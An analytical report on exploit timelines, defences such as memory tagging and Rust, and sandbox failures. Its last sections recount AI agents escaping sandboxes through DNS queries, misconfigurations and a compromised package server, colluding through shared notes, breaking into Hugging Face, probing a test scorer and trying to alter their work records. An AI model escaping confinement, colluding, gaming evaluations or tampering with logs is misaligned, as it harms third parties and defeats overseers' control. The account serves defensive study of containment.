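All of these counts depend on somebody publishing a flaw or noticing an attack. In 2017 the research organisation RAND obtained data on zero-days that their owners had kept private. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) aimed to help governments decide whether to stockpile such flaws or report them. Keeping a flaw secret leaves everybody exposed, and the decision depends partly on how likely somebody else is to find it. Ablon's (2017) conference talk about the research, also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, describes a sample of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016.

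RAND estimated that an exploit and its underlying flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. In any one year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of a given stockpile of flaws. Motherboard reported this result in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Heartbleed, which two teams found within two weeks of each other, was therefore unusual. Exploit developers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding an exploitable flaw.

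RAND's sample contained only exploits that skilled people had finished, so the 22-day figure excludes abandoned attempts. The study also predates AI agents. Anthropic's model built one of its more complicated Linux exploits in less than a day. If many people search the same programs with similar models, they may also find the same flaws more often than RAND's developers did. Nobody has published a comparable study of private zero-days from the AI period.

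### How a patch helped attackers in the PaperCut campaign

In August 2026 an attacker used AI agents to work back from a patch to the flaw it fixed, then broke into hundreds of organisations. Software by Brumley and colleagues had already worked back from patches to flaws in 2008.

PaperCut makes print management software, and many of its customers are schools. On 27 August the company announced that attackers were exploiting zero-days in PaperCut NG and PaperCut MF. An emergency patch and two CVE numbers followed a day later, according to the security company watchTowr. Its researchers then found that attackers could get around the patch, so PaperCut had to issue a second one.

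GreyNoise (2026), which runs a network of sensors that attract attacks, reconstructed what one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, did next. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, the attacker downloaded PaperCut's announcement and copies of the software from before and after the patch. The attacker also searched for published exploits. About an hour later, the AI agents were comparing the two versions and developing exploits. They practised on a private copy of a vulnerable network, and at 18:39, just under four hours after the download, they ran code on a real victim's server in Australia. By 21:00 they had domain administrator rights there, which means control of the organisation's Windows network.

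The main campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of agents, running a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex software, broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including China and Kazakhstan, but they broke into servers in both.

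The agents collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 servers and deeper system secrets from 147, but they became domain administrators at only 12 organisations. GreyNoise takes this as evidence that ordinary security measures still help, and reports that a web application firewall, which filters traffic before it reaches a server, stopped at least one attack. But the attacker hadn't yet followed up on every break-in, so some of the other victims may have been lucky rather than well protected.

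The PaperCut attacks also show that estimates of speed can disagree and still be correct, because they measure different intervals. Other attackers had used the flaws before the CVE records existed, so the Zero Day Clock's method would record a delay of zero. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that CISA listed the flaws on 31 August, three days after they got their CVE numbers. The attacker whom GreyNoise tracked reached the first victim four days after PaperCut's announcement but less than four hours after starting work, and only that last figure measures how long it took to build the exploit.

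The patch gave this attacker a way to find the faulty code without discovering the flaw independently. From then on, every PaperCut customer who hadn't installed the patch faced more attackers than before. Still, the case isn't a good argument for keeping patches secret, since attackers were exploiting the flaws before PaperCut released a patch.

### How long organisations take to patch

The credit-rating company Moody's studied how quickly organisations patch flaws because an attack can affect their ability to repay debts. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, only 20 days less than the 107-day median for others. CISA's June 2026 order requires US federal agencies to fix the most urgent flaws within three days.

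VulnCheck's median of 80 days describes the first known attack on each flaw anywhere in the world, and most organisations will never encounter that attack. Comparing it with the 87 days therefore doesn't show that attackers beat defenders by a week. Each organisation needs to patch its own machines before an attack reaches them. For PaperCut customers with servers open to the internet, the attacks came within days. If they had patched at the median speed in Moody's study, most would still have been vulnerable when the campaign ended on 2 September. They may well have patched faster, because PaperCut's announcement was urgent and widely reported.

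Moody's used data that the security-ratings company Bitsight had collected by February 2026, covering flaws disclosed in the previous two years. Moody's warns that both attackers and defenders may have changed pace since then. Administrators now have more updates to install. Poireault reports that Microsoft broke its own record for the number of security updates in three monthly releases in a row.

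### How well EPSS predicts exploitation

If attackers use only about one flaw in a hundred, an organisation that knew which one could save most of its effort. EPSS is designed to predict this. Empirical Security reports a score of 0.633 for the latest version, compared with about 0.025 for random guessing.

Those figures fit a standard measure called average precision. To calculate it, one goes down the ranking from the top and, at each flaw that attackers exploited, records what share of the flaws up to that point were exploited. The score is the average of those shares. Random guessing scores the same as the overall rate of exploitation, so that rate would be about 2.5 percent in the company's test data. This is about eleven times Google's rate, probably because the test also counts attacks on older flaws.

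A score of 0.633 is good for such a rare event. If it meant that 63 of the top 100 flaws on a list were exploited, a defender who fixed all 100 would waste effort on 37, compared with 97 or 98 if they had chosen 100 at random. But many exploited flaws are further down the list, so a low EPSS score doesn't make a flaw safe to ignore.

The score probably also overstates how much warning defenders get. EPSS draws on exploit databases and reports of attacks, and attackers keep using old flaws for years, so some of its correct predictions are that existing attacks will continue. Predicting the first attack on a new flaw is harder, and the published figure doesn't show how well EPSS does that. EPSS can't warn of attacks that begin before a flaw has a CVE record. VulnCheck's figures suggest that nearly a quarter of newly exploited flaws are attacked on or before the day their record appears, and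 EPSS would give little or no warning of those.

### Attacks that nobody detects, and the part AI plays

Counts of exploited flaws include only detected attacks. In a report on zero-days in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that it may not know of all of them and that its totals change as past incidents come to light. VulnCheck's decoys, which are real vulnerable machines, recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws in its latest count. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Jericho's database includes more than 800 exploited vulnerabilities without CVE numbers, so counts based on CVEs miss them.

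Better record-keeping can look like an increase in attacks. VulnCheck traces much of the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to WordPress plugins. That growth came after three WordPress security companies began assigning CVE numbers to plugin flaws on a large scale. Attackers may have been exploiting similar flaws before then, but flaws without CVE numbers would not have been counted.

AI's contribution to the change is even harder to establish. Rapid7 attributes the shorter delays in its 2025 data to AI and automation, but the time between a CVE's publication and its listing by CISA does not show what tools attackers used. Google's researchers, quoted by Greig (2026) in *Google*, are more cautious and say only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to analyse patches with AI than to discover new zero-days.

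Investigators sometimes infer the use of AI from the code. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes an exploit from May 2026 that Google called the first confirmed case of criminals developing a zero-day with AI. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used AI because the code was formatted like a textbook and contained a made-up severity score. These are good clues, but a criminal could remove them, and a person could have written part of the code.

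The evidence in the PaperCut case is much more direct. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* is based on files the attacker left exposed, including the agents' notes on completed work, obstacles and what to try next. The files leave little doubt that AI agents did much of the work, but they do not show how much longer the attacker would have needed without them. Several groups, including ransomware gangs, had already widely exploited a different PaperCut flaw in 2023, before coding agents of this kind were available.

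## Which defences have made exploits rarer

A patch removes one vulnerability, and it helps only the customers who install it. Developers also build defences against flaws that nobody has found yet. Some remove a whole class of fault, for instance through a programming language that rules out a certain kind of mistake. Mitigations leave the faults in place but block a step needed to exploit them. Other defences, such as Chrome's sandbox, limit the damage after an exploit has worked.

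The removal of faults is easier to measure than the effect of a mitigation. If a language prevents mistakes, the number of reported flaws should fall. A mitigation doesn't change that number, so researchers have to count exploits or failed attempts, and hardly anybody records failed attempts.

### What four mitigations deny an attacker

The best-known mitigations make it harder to exploit the buffer overflows typical of 1990s attacks. In those attacks, the buffer was usually on the *stack*, the region of memory where each function keeps its working data. The attacker's excess input overwrote the nearby return address, which determines where the program continues when the function ends.

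A *stack canary* is a secret random number between the buffer and the return address. The program checks it before the function returns. An overflow that runs as far as the return address also changes the canary, so the check fails and the program stops. The canary doesn't help if the attacker can write directly to a chosen place in memory, or has read the canary through another flaw and can write the same number back.

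*Non-executable memory* prevents attackers from running code supplied as data. The operating system marks the stack and other data regions as non-executable, and the processor will not run instructions stored there. According to *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, Microsoft advertised this feature of Windows XP Service Pack 2 as its answer to buffer overflows.

Attackers responded by using code that was already in the program. An ordinary program contains many short sequences of instructions that end with a "return" instruction, which takes the next address from the stack and jumps to it. In *return-oriented programming*, the attacker fills the stack with the addresses of these sequences. Each sequence does one small thing, such as copying a value, and its return starts the next. The attacker's input contains only addresses and data, so the attack works even though the processor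 won't run instructions from the stack.

Non-executable memory still makes the attack harder, because the attacker must know where the fragments are. *Address randomisation* hides their locations by placing code and data at different addresses each time the program starts. A wrong guess usually crashes the program. But the fragments within a library normally keep their positions relative to one another, so one leaked address can be enough to locate them all.

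*Control-flow integrity* restricts where a program may jump. Before certain jumps, a check compares the destination with those the original code allows, so an attacker can no longer join fragments of code freely. Since 2018, Apple's chips have had a related defence that attaches a cryptographic code to an address and verifies that code before the address is used. Attackers can still change a program's data while the program follows a permitted path, as in the exploit against Dullien's linked-list server.

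### Whether raising the cost is enough

Dullien compares a mitigation aimed at one technique to banning one idiom in a programming language. If a language no longer allowed one kind of loop, programmers would write the same programs with another kind. They would lose some time, but only once, and so would an attacker who returns to the same target. Dullien makes an exception for an idiom so important that it is hard to do without.

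The history he cites supports him. An early stack canary called StackGuard appeared in 1998, and in 2002 Gerardo Richarte published four tricks to bypass it and a similar product. Researchers proposed control-flow integrity in 2005, and papers from 2014 to 2016 described attacks that it didn't prevent. But while a published bypass shows that a mitigation can fail, it doesn't show how many attackers the mitigation has stopped.

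Dullien also doubts that adding randomness beyond address randomisation helps much if attackers can still read crucial parts of memory. He prefers mitigations that detect corruption and stop the program, such as a strong stack canary, though a canary catches only one kind of corruption, and only if the program reaches the check.

The main reply to Dullien is that even a one-off cost deters many attackers. Calif, a security company that has broken some of Apple's defences, describes mitigation as making exploitation more expensive when one can't prevent it. Dullien's argument fits a well-funded attacker who targets the same product for years, but a criminal who can choose among thousands of products may pick an easier one. The vendor can also keep changing the product. iVerify, a mobile security company, points out that Apple adds mitigations every year, and that similar bugs are much harder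 to exploit on an iPhone than on other systems.

Unreliable exploits are also less useful. On a journalist's phone, repeated crashes can give investigators a reason to look, and the attacker may lose an exploit chain that cost millions of dollars. Unreliability matters less on a server that restarts automatically after a crash, because the attacker may be able to try again hundreds of times.

In the ExploitGym experiment, even the best model repeated fewer than a third of its successes once standard defences were turned on. The defences seem to have stopped most of the agents' attempts, even though attackers have known for years how to bypass defences of this kind. A patient attacker might have bypassed more of them than the agents did within their two-hour limit.

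### Memory tagging on Apple's devices

*Memory tagging* is closer to what Dullien wants, because it detects several kinds of corruption as they happen. The hardware gives each small piece of memory a tag, and a pointer (a stored address) carries the tag of the memory it may use. If the pointer's tag differs from the memory's tag, the processor blocks the access and the operating system can stop the program.

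Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how memory tagging works against two common flaws. Neighbouring blocks of memory have different tags, so an overflow from one into the next causes a mismatch. When a program releases a block and reuses it for something else, the system changes the tag, so an old pointer to the block no longer works. This blocks many *use-after-free* attacks, which rely on a program using memory it has already released.

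Each tag has four bits and covers 16 bytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI*, so the tags take up about 3 percent of memory. Four bits allow only 16 values, so an attacker would guess a random tag correctly about one time in 16, and two in a row about one time in 256. Each wrong guess could crash the program. An attacker who learns the tags doesn't have to guess, so the tags must stay secret.

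Arm, which designs the processor architecture that most phones use, published its tagging specification in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple thought it too weak as a defence. In one mode, the processor reported a tag mismatch only after a delay, which gave an attacker time to act. The hardware also didn't check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. Arm worked with Apple on a stronger version, published in 2022. Researchers later showed that attackers could work out the tags on Google's Pixel phones from side effects of *speculative execution*, in which a processor guesses what it will do next and starts early. Apple designed its chips so that the tags don't affect speculative execution.

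Apple introduced its system with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. It protects the kernel and more than 70 other processes, and combines memory tagging with allocators that keep different types of data apart. Apple's own attack team, which had tested the design since 2020, tried to rebuild real spyware chains that had worked against earlier devices. The team tried replacing the blocked steps with new bugs, but couldn't get any of the chains working again. Some flaws survive, such as an overflow within a single block, because all the memory in a block has the same tag.

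Apple built the defence and judged its tests, and a failed attack is weak evidence that a system is safe. In May 2026 the company Calif announced the first public exploit that corrupts macOS kernel memory on an M5 Mac with the new protection on. The exploit used two vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user full control of the computer. It was a "data-only" attack, which control-flow integrity isn't designed to prevent. Calif used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to help find the bugs and develop the exploit, but credits human experts with much of the work of getting past the protection.

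The team found the bugs on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May. Calif had already been studying how to build exploits that survive memory tagging, and an exploit needs to get past the defence only once, so comparing those six days with Apple's five years of development is misleading. Lautier reports in *Des chercheurs contournent la protection "inviolable" des Mac M5* that Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.5 and that an attacker needed to have access to the machine already. A remote attacker would have needed at least one more exploit to get that access.

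Researchers later got past the protection on iPhones too. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* covers one such *jailbreak*, an exploit that removes a phone's built-in restrictions, and Apple's response. Cybernews' *Apple’s Lockdown Mode faces fresh scrutiny after iPhone jailbreak video* reports that Calif jailbroke iPhone 18 models running iOS 27.1. Calif then released a video of a malicious PDF triggering a jailbreak on a phone in Lockdown Mode, which switches off features to reduce the attack surface. The phone stayed jailbroken after an update to iOS 27.2. This doesn't show that the same PDF would work on a phone that already had the update, and Calif hasn't published the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

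Some evidence also suggests that the protection stops attacks in practice. ElcomSoft's *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* reports that the company's software for extracting data from phones worked on devices with older chips but failed on those with the A19 or M5, and attributes this to security built into the hardware. The result doesn't depend on Apple's own tests, and ElcomSoft, which sells such tools, has no commercial reason to exaggerate how hard Apple's devices are to break into. But the comparison covers only one company's tool, and the newer chips may differ in other ways that matter.

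### Memory-safe languages on Android

Tagging detects memory errors when a program runs, whereas a *memory-safe language* prevents most of them. In C and C++, the languages of most operating systems, programmers have to check lengths and track which memory is still in use. Rust does most of this for them. Its compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, and the finished program checks lengths as it runs. In ordinary Rust code, Heartbleed's oversized copy would have caused an error instead of leaking memory. Programmers can bypass some of the rules in sections marked "unsafe", which operating systems need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

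Since 2019, Google has written more and more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left much of the old code in place. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024. Their share of Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 percent to 24 percent over six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025.

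These figures include minor flaws, and memory errors can make up a larger share of the serious ones. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* attributes over 60 percent of high-severity vulnerabilities to memory-safety bugs, though that figure is linked to a 2021 article and may be out of date.

Besides adopting Rust, Android gained a hardened memory allocator, several error detectors and more fuzzing, according to TechRadar's *Google says Rust is the key to cutting Android vulnerabilities*. Comparing languages within Android therefore gives better evidence about Rust than the overall trend does. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million, which would mean about 5,000 vulnerabilities in 5 million lines.

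The comparison isn't entirely fair. Researchers have had more time to search the older C and C++ code, and developers may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work. But even if somebody found nine more flaws in the Rust code, its flaw density would still be 500 times lower than that of the C and C++ code. About 4 percent of the Rust code, or about 200,000 lines, is in "unsafe" sections. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they should have contained about 200 flaws.

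Google fixed the one known flaw, a buffer overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF, before any public release. Android's hardened allocator would also have made the flaw unexploitable. The allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with pages the program can't access, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently corrupting other data.

Rust also seems to save Google's developers time. They spend about 25 percent less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. This makes Rust easier to adopt than a defence that slows every program down. But the Rust compiler can't check whether a program is meant to show a visitor somebody else's records, so SQL injection and many other logic errors remain possible.

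### What the seL4 proof guarantees

A mathematical proof can also rule out mistakes of logic. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with roughly 10,000 lines of code. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its C code does only what a formal specification allows. In Dullien's terms, they wrote down the intended machine and proved that the program imitates it correctly. If the proof's assumptions are true, no input can make the verified code overflow a buffer, use freed memory or do anything else the specification forbids.

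Later proofs showed that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing data they have no right to, provided the designers set up the permissions correctly. For some processors, researchers also proved that the compiled kernel matches its C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. These guarantees apply only to particular versions and configurations of the kernel.

The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that certain unverified parts, such as the startup code, are correct. It also assumes that devices that can write directly to memory are trustworthy or restricted by other hardware. The guarantee that programs can't read each other's data doesn't cover everything an attacker might learn from timing. Rowhammer violates the assumption about hardware, so the proof, unlike Dullien's flat-array proof, gives no protection against a flipped bit.

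Programs that run on seL4 can still have flaws. A faulty mail program could leak every message it has permission to read, even if the kernel works as specified. A web browser has millions of lines of code, so proving the same properties about it would be much harder.

### What the comparisons leave open

Google's figures show that Android has fewer memory-safety flaws, but not how many attacks this prevented. A few useful flaws may be enough for an attacker. Vander Stoep argues that removing most memory-safety flaws also strengthens other defences, because attackers often chain such flaws to get past those defences. This is plausible, but he doesn't report a matching fall in exploits.

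People may also have turned to other kinds of flaw. If the Tech Tribune's counts and percentages cover the same vulnerabilities, Android had about 70 flaws other than memory errors in 2019 and perhaps 150 in 2024. Researchers may have looked harder for these flaws once memory errors became scarce, or Android may have had more code to search. Attackers can also target other products, such as website software, which already accounts for many newly exploited flaws and where memory tagging would rarely help.

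The iPhone evidence has a similar problem. Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, reports that the first jailbreak for iOS 26 took 326 days and worked only on a few older iPhones, which lack memory tagging. We would expect this if memory tagging had pushed people towards easier targets. But Bada also asks who still needs a jailbreak now that European rules have made Apple open up the iPhone somewhat. If fewer people want one, fewer will work on it, and the wait will be longer even if the phone is no harder to attack.

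Undetected attacks make a defence's record look better than it is. Cybernews quotes Apple as saying it knows of no successful attack by commercial spyware on a device in Lockdown Mode. People who use Lockdown Mode are likely targets for such spyware, so the statement is some evidence that the mode works. But it covers only the attacks that Apple learned about.

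## Why sandboxes fail

Memory-safe languages and memory tagging still leave some faults attackers can use, so sandbox designers assume an attacker may already control the program inside. Developers now run AI agents in sandboxes too, and in 2026 agents escaped from several of them.

### The reference monitor and the confinement problem

In 1972 the security consultant James Anderson wrote a planning study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. He described an ideal mechanism, the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. It has to meet three requirements:

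- It is always invoked, so no program can get at anything without a check.
- It is tamper-proof, so no program can change it or switch it off.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A sandbox is an attempt to build a reference monitor around untrusted code. The size limit is the hardest requirement to meet, because it applies to the whole trusted computing base. The seL4 kernel is small enough for a mathematical proof, but most sandboxes depend on much more code. A *container* gives a program its own view of the files and the network, but the program still uses the host computer's kernel. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. A *virtual machine* (VM) imitates a whole computer with its own kernel. To escape, code has to break through the software that runs the VM. That software can be much smaller than a kernel, but it has to imitate disks, network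 cards and other devices.

Butler Lampson pointed out in 1973 that controlling access to files and devices doesn't stop a program from leaking the data it's given. Suppose a customer enters private data into a tax calculator written by someone else. The calculator could save a copy for its owner or hide some of the data in the bill. It could also alternate between keeping the computer busy and leaving it idle, while another program measures the changes in speed to read the message. Lampson called this last method a *covert channel*, because nobody meant it to carry information. He called the task of preventing all these leaks the *confinement problem*.

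Two programs that share hardware can nearly always affect each other's speed, so designers usually try to make covert channels slow. How well this protects a secret depends on the secret's size. At one bit per second, leaking a 16-megabyte file would take about four years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes.

### Why the sandbox has an attack surface

To be useful, a sandboxed program needs memory, files and usually some way to send its results out, so the sandbox has to process its requests for them. If the program is hostile, every request is an attacker's input crossing a trust boundary into software with more privileges. That software can have a missing length check or a badly written permission rule like any other. A fault there is also more useful to an attacker, because exploiting it gives them the privileges of the software that was supposed to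 enforce the limits.

A sandbox therefore replaces a large attack surface with a smaller one, whose size depends on what the program needs to do. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the compromises in the sandbox for Codex, its coding agent. By default, the agent's commands can change files in the project folder but can't use the network. They can also read most other files on the computer, because compilers and similar tools depend on files outside the project. This means the commands may be able to read passwords or access keys, although the network block stops them from uploading these directly.

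OpenAI also describes a way around the Codex sandbox that doesn't require a flaw in the sandbox. An agent could alter a tool in the project folder that it has permission to change, and the user's editor might later run that tool outside the sandbox.

Sandboxes fail because the isolating software has a flaw, because somebody configured it wrongly, or because it lets the program use a service that has more access than the program does. Many real failures combine these causes.

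### Flaws in the isolating software

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work on a personal computer. It works on the files in a folder the user connects. On a Mac, the local version runs the agent in a Linux VM. In July 2026, the company Accomplish AI showed that the agent could escape the VM and read or write files all over the Mac. According to The Hacker News, Accomplish AI's researchers connected one folder and sent one short message, and the Mac showed no permission prompt.

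The escape depended on two faults. Anthropic's software had shared the Mac's entire disk with the VM, though only the VM's administrator account could see it. The VM's Linux kernel also had a recently disclosed flaw that let an ordinary account become administrator. If the software had shared only the connected folder, an agent that became administrator could have reached only that folder. The escape didn't require a flaw in the virtualization software, because Anthropic's settings had already made the disk available.

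Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people ran Cowork locally. Anthropic closed Accomplish AI's report as "informative", a label companies use for reports they don't plan to treat as vulnerabilities, and didn't issue a fix. The newest version of Cowork runs the agent in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but people who run it locally are still exposed. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the problem as partially mitigated, which is more accurate than The Hacker News calling it "patched" at one point, a description that doesn't fit the rest of its account.

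Oren Yomtov, who led the research, argues that faster patching wouldn't solve the problem, because flaws of this kind regularly appear in the same part of the Linux kernel. He may be overstating this when he says that users are always one bug behind, but his remedy doesn't depend on that claim. He recommends sharing only the connected folders, which would also protect the rest of the disk from the next kernel flaw.

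### Misconfigurations

Isolation software can work correctly and still not help if somebody leaves a route around it open. ZME Science's *Chat GPT's new O1 model escaped its environment* describes an early case from 2024, in which OpenAI's o1 model was given a hacking exercise whose target failed to start. The model explored the network and found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the service that managed the containers. It used that service to start a new copy of the target in a way that revealed the answer. OpenAI replied that it hadn't relied on that boundary for security, so the model never threatened anything outside the test.

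In July 2026, the security company Irregular notified OpenAI of a more serious mistake. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected. In one test, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real domain, so the instruction to attack it also pointed to a real organisation. Anthropic has identified three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into real organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* distinguishes cases like Irregular's, where a configuration error left the route open, from those where models exploited a vulnerability to get out.

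A sandbox can also fail to start. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, offers a sandbox for agents on its platform. If a job lacks the required software or permissions, the agent runs without the sandbox, and the only sign is a warning in the log. This breaks Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked. Administrators can now make such jobs stop instead, but GitLab warns that even this setting can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own software image.

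On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet from a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that its task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues. The search tool didn't help, and the network blocked direct visits to search engines. But the sandbox's Domain Name System (DNS) service, which translates website names into numerical addresses, passed queries to the outside world, and the agent used this to exchange messages with a public chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the agent sent at least 20 questions, including "What is the capital of France".

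The monitoring worked better than the automatic stop. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff got an urgent alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first answer, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and the agent continued for almost two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI then blocked the route in two separate layers and paused the training of its most capable models.

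### Services that reach further than the sandbox

Norm Hardy described the third kind of failure in 1988, in *The Confused Deputy*. A company let its customers use a compiler that could write to a protected folder, where it recorded usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. A customer asked the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills. The customer had no right to change that file, but the write succeeded because the compiler did. The compiler had no way to distinguish writing the customer's output, which should have used the customer's authority, from writing its statistics, which required its own.

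Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties without distinguishing which one it was acting for. His remedy was for the customer to pass the compiler permission to write to a file along with the file's name. A customer without permission to change the bills could not have passed that permission to the compiler.

Many sandboxes contain potential deputies because they have an *allowlist*, a list of services that the program inside may contact. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that people usually judge each service by what data could leave through it. They should also ask what the service can reach, because an agent that tricks or takes over the service can use its connections, which may include internet access that the agent lacks.

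Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation, had a flaw of this type. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how the security start-up AIR got data past the sandbox's allowlist. When computers set up an encrypted connection, they check each other's digital certificates, which can involve contacting another server. AIR made a certificate that caused an approved server to contact an unapproved one and send it data, while the sandbox detected only the connection to the approved server.

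AIR reported the flaw to Vercel, which replied that it needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix it. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule that out. AIR sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from attention to such flaws. Its demonstration leaked data, which is less serious than taking control of the host computer.

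A flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which Docker patched on 30 November 2026, also involved a deputy. The deputy was a proxy outside the VM that held access keys and added them to the agent's requests, so that the agent never saw them. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that a change to a third-party add-on could make the proxy send keys to destinations the user had never approved. The attacker didn't need to escape from the VM. The patched version sends each key only to destinations approved for that key, which is close to Hardy's remedy because it ties the authority to a particular use.

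### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents exploited all three kinds of weakness when they broke into Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent model used only for research. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but OpenAI let the agents install the software packages they needed from Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing packages. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, which could fetch packages from the internet. OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble back to May.

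| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | Agents in training failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but began leaving notes for one another there |
| 26 May | Agents got Artifactory to fetch material from the internet for them |
| 26 June | ExploitGym agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the test, but the responders on call advised that it didn't need to stop |
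| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI took the compromised copy offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
| 8 to 9 July | Agents used another unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the test and discover the connection with Hugging Face |

The agents didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to leave the notes. OpenAI had put them in separate sandboxes to isolate them from one another, but it connected them all to Artifactory and gave many of them the same credentials. An agent that could store something there could leave a message for the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) observes that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users apart.

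On 26 May, Artifactory acted as a confused deputy through a *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address that the attacker can't reach. In June, Artifactory failed to check a signature, so it accepted a forged credential and returned a genuine one with administrator rights. GitLab says the agents escaped through these two flaws in the first hour of the July incident, but OpenAI dates them to earlier episodes and attributes the July escape to a separate vulnerability.

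OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July, and the agents found another within three days. Willison (2026) counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI in the notes for a later release of Artifactory. With that many unknown flaws in a single program, blocking them one at a time was unlikely to contain the agents. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents' access to such a service was "entirely unnecessary". That may be too strong, since some tasks did require software packages, but OpenAI later removed Artifactory from the research environment, so it evidently found another way to run those tasks.

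After reaching the internet, the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials in publicly readable places. They used these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of its production workers and download four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

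Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their work.

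OpenAI says the agents attacked to steal the solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret values that counted as answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the values. METR's explanation fits this better, because agents that could already calculate the answers had little reason to steal them. But METR used AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report. METR also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report, so most of the technical details come from OpenAI alone.

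The link between OpenAI and the attack is better supported. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation, and it had already replaced some of the stolen credentials that OpenAI recovered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI failed to act on the earlier episodes. By 5 July, staff knew that agents had taken over Artifactory, but OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet see the significance of the messages between agents. Before the attack began, the people who might have stopped the test had evidence that the sandbox had failed.

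### OpenAI's containment tests

After the September incident, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack isolated copies of its research systems. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* lists three goals: reaching the live internet, crossing an internal security boundary and communicating between isolated sandboxes. The agents had access to code and configuration details that an outside attacker might lack. In some tests, OpenAI assumed the inner defences had already failed and gave an agent full control of its host machine.

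The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) reports that the agents found ways out of virtual machines and routes to the internet through the services OpenAI used for measurements, logs and logins. Such services are easy to overlook because they exist to run or supervise the system, but they accept input from many machines and may have wide network access.

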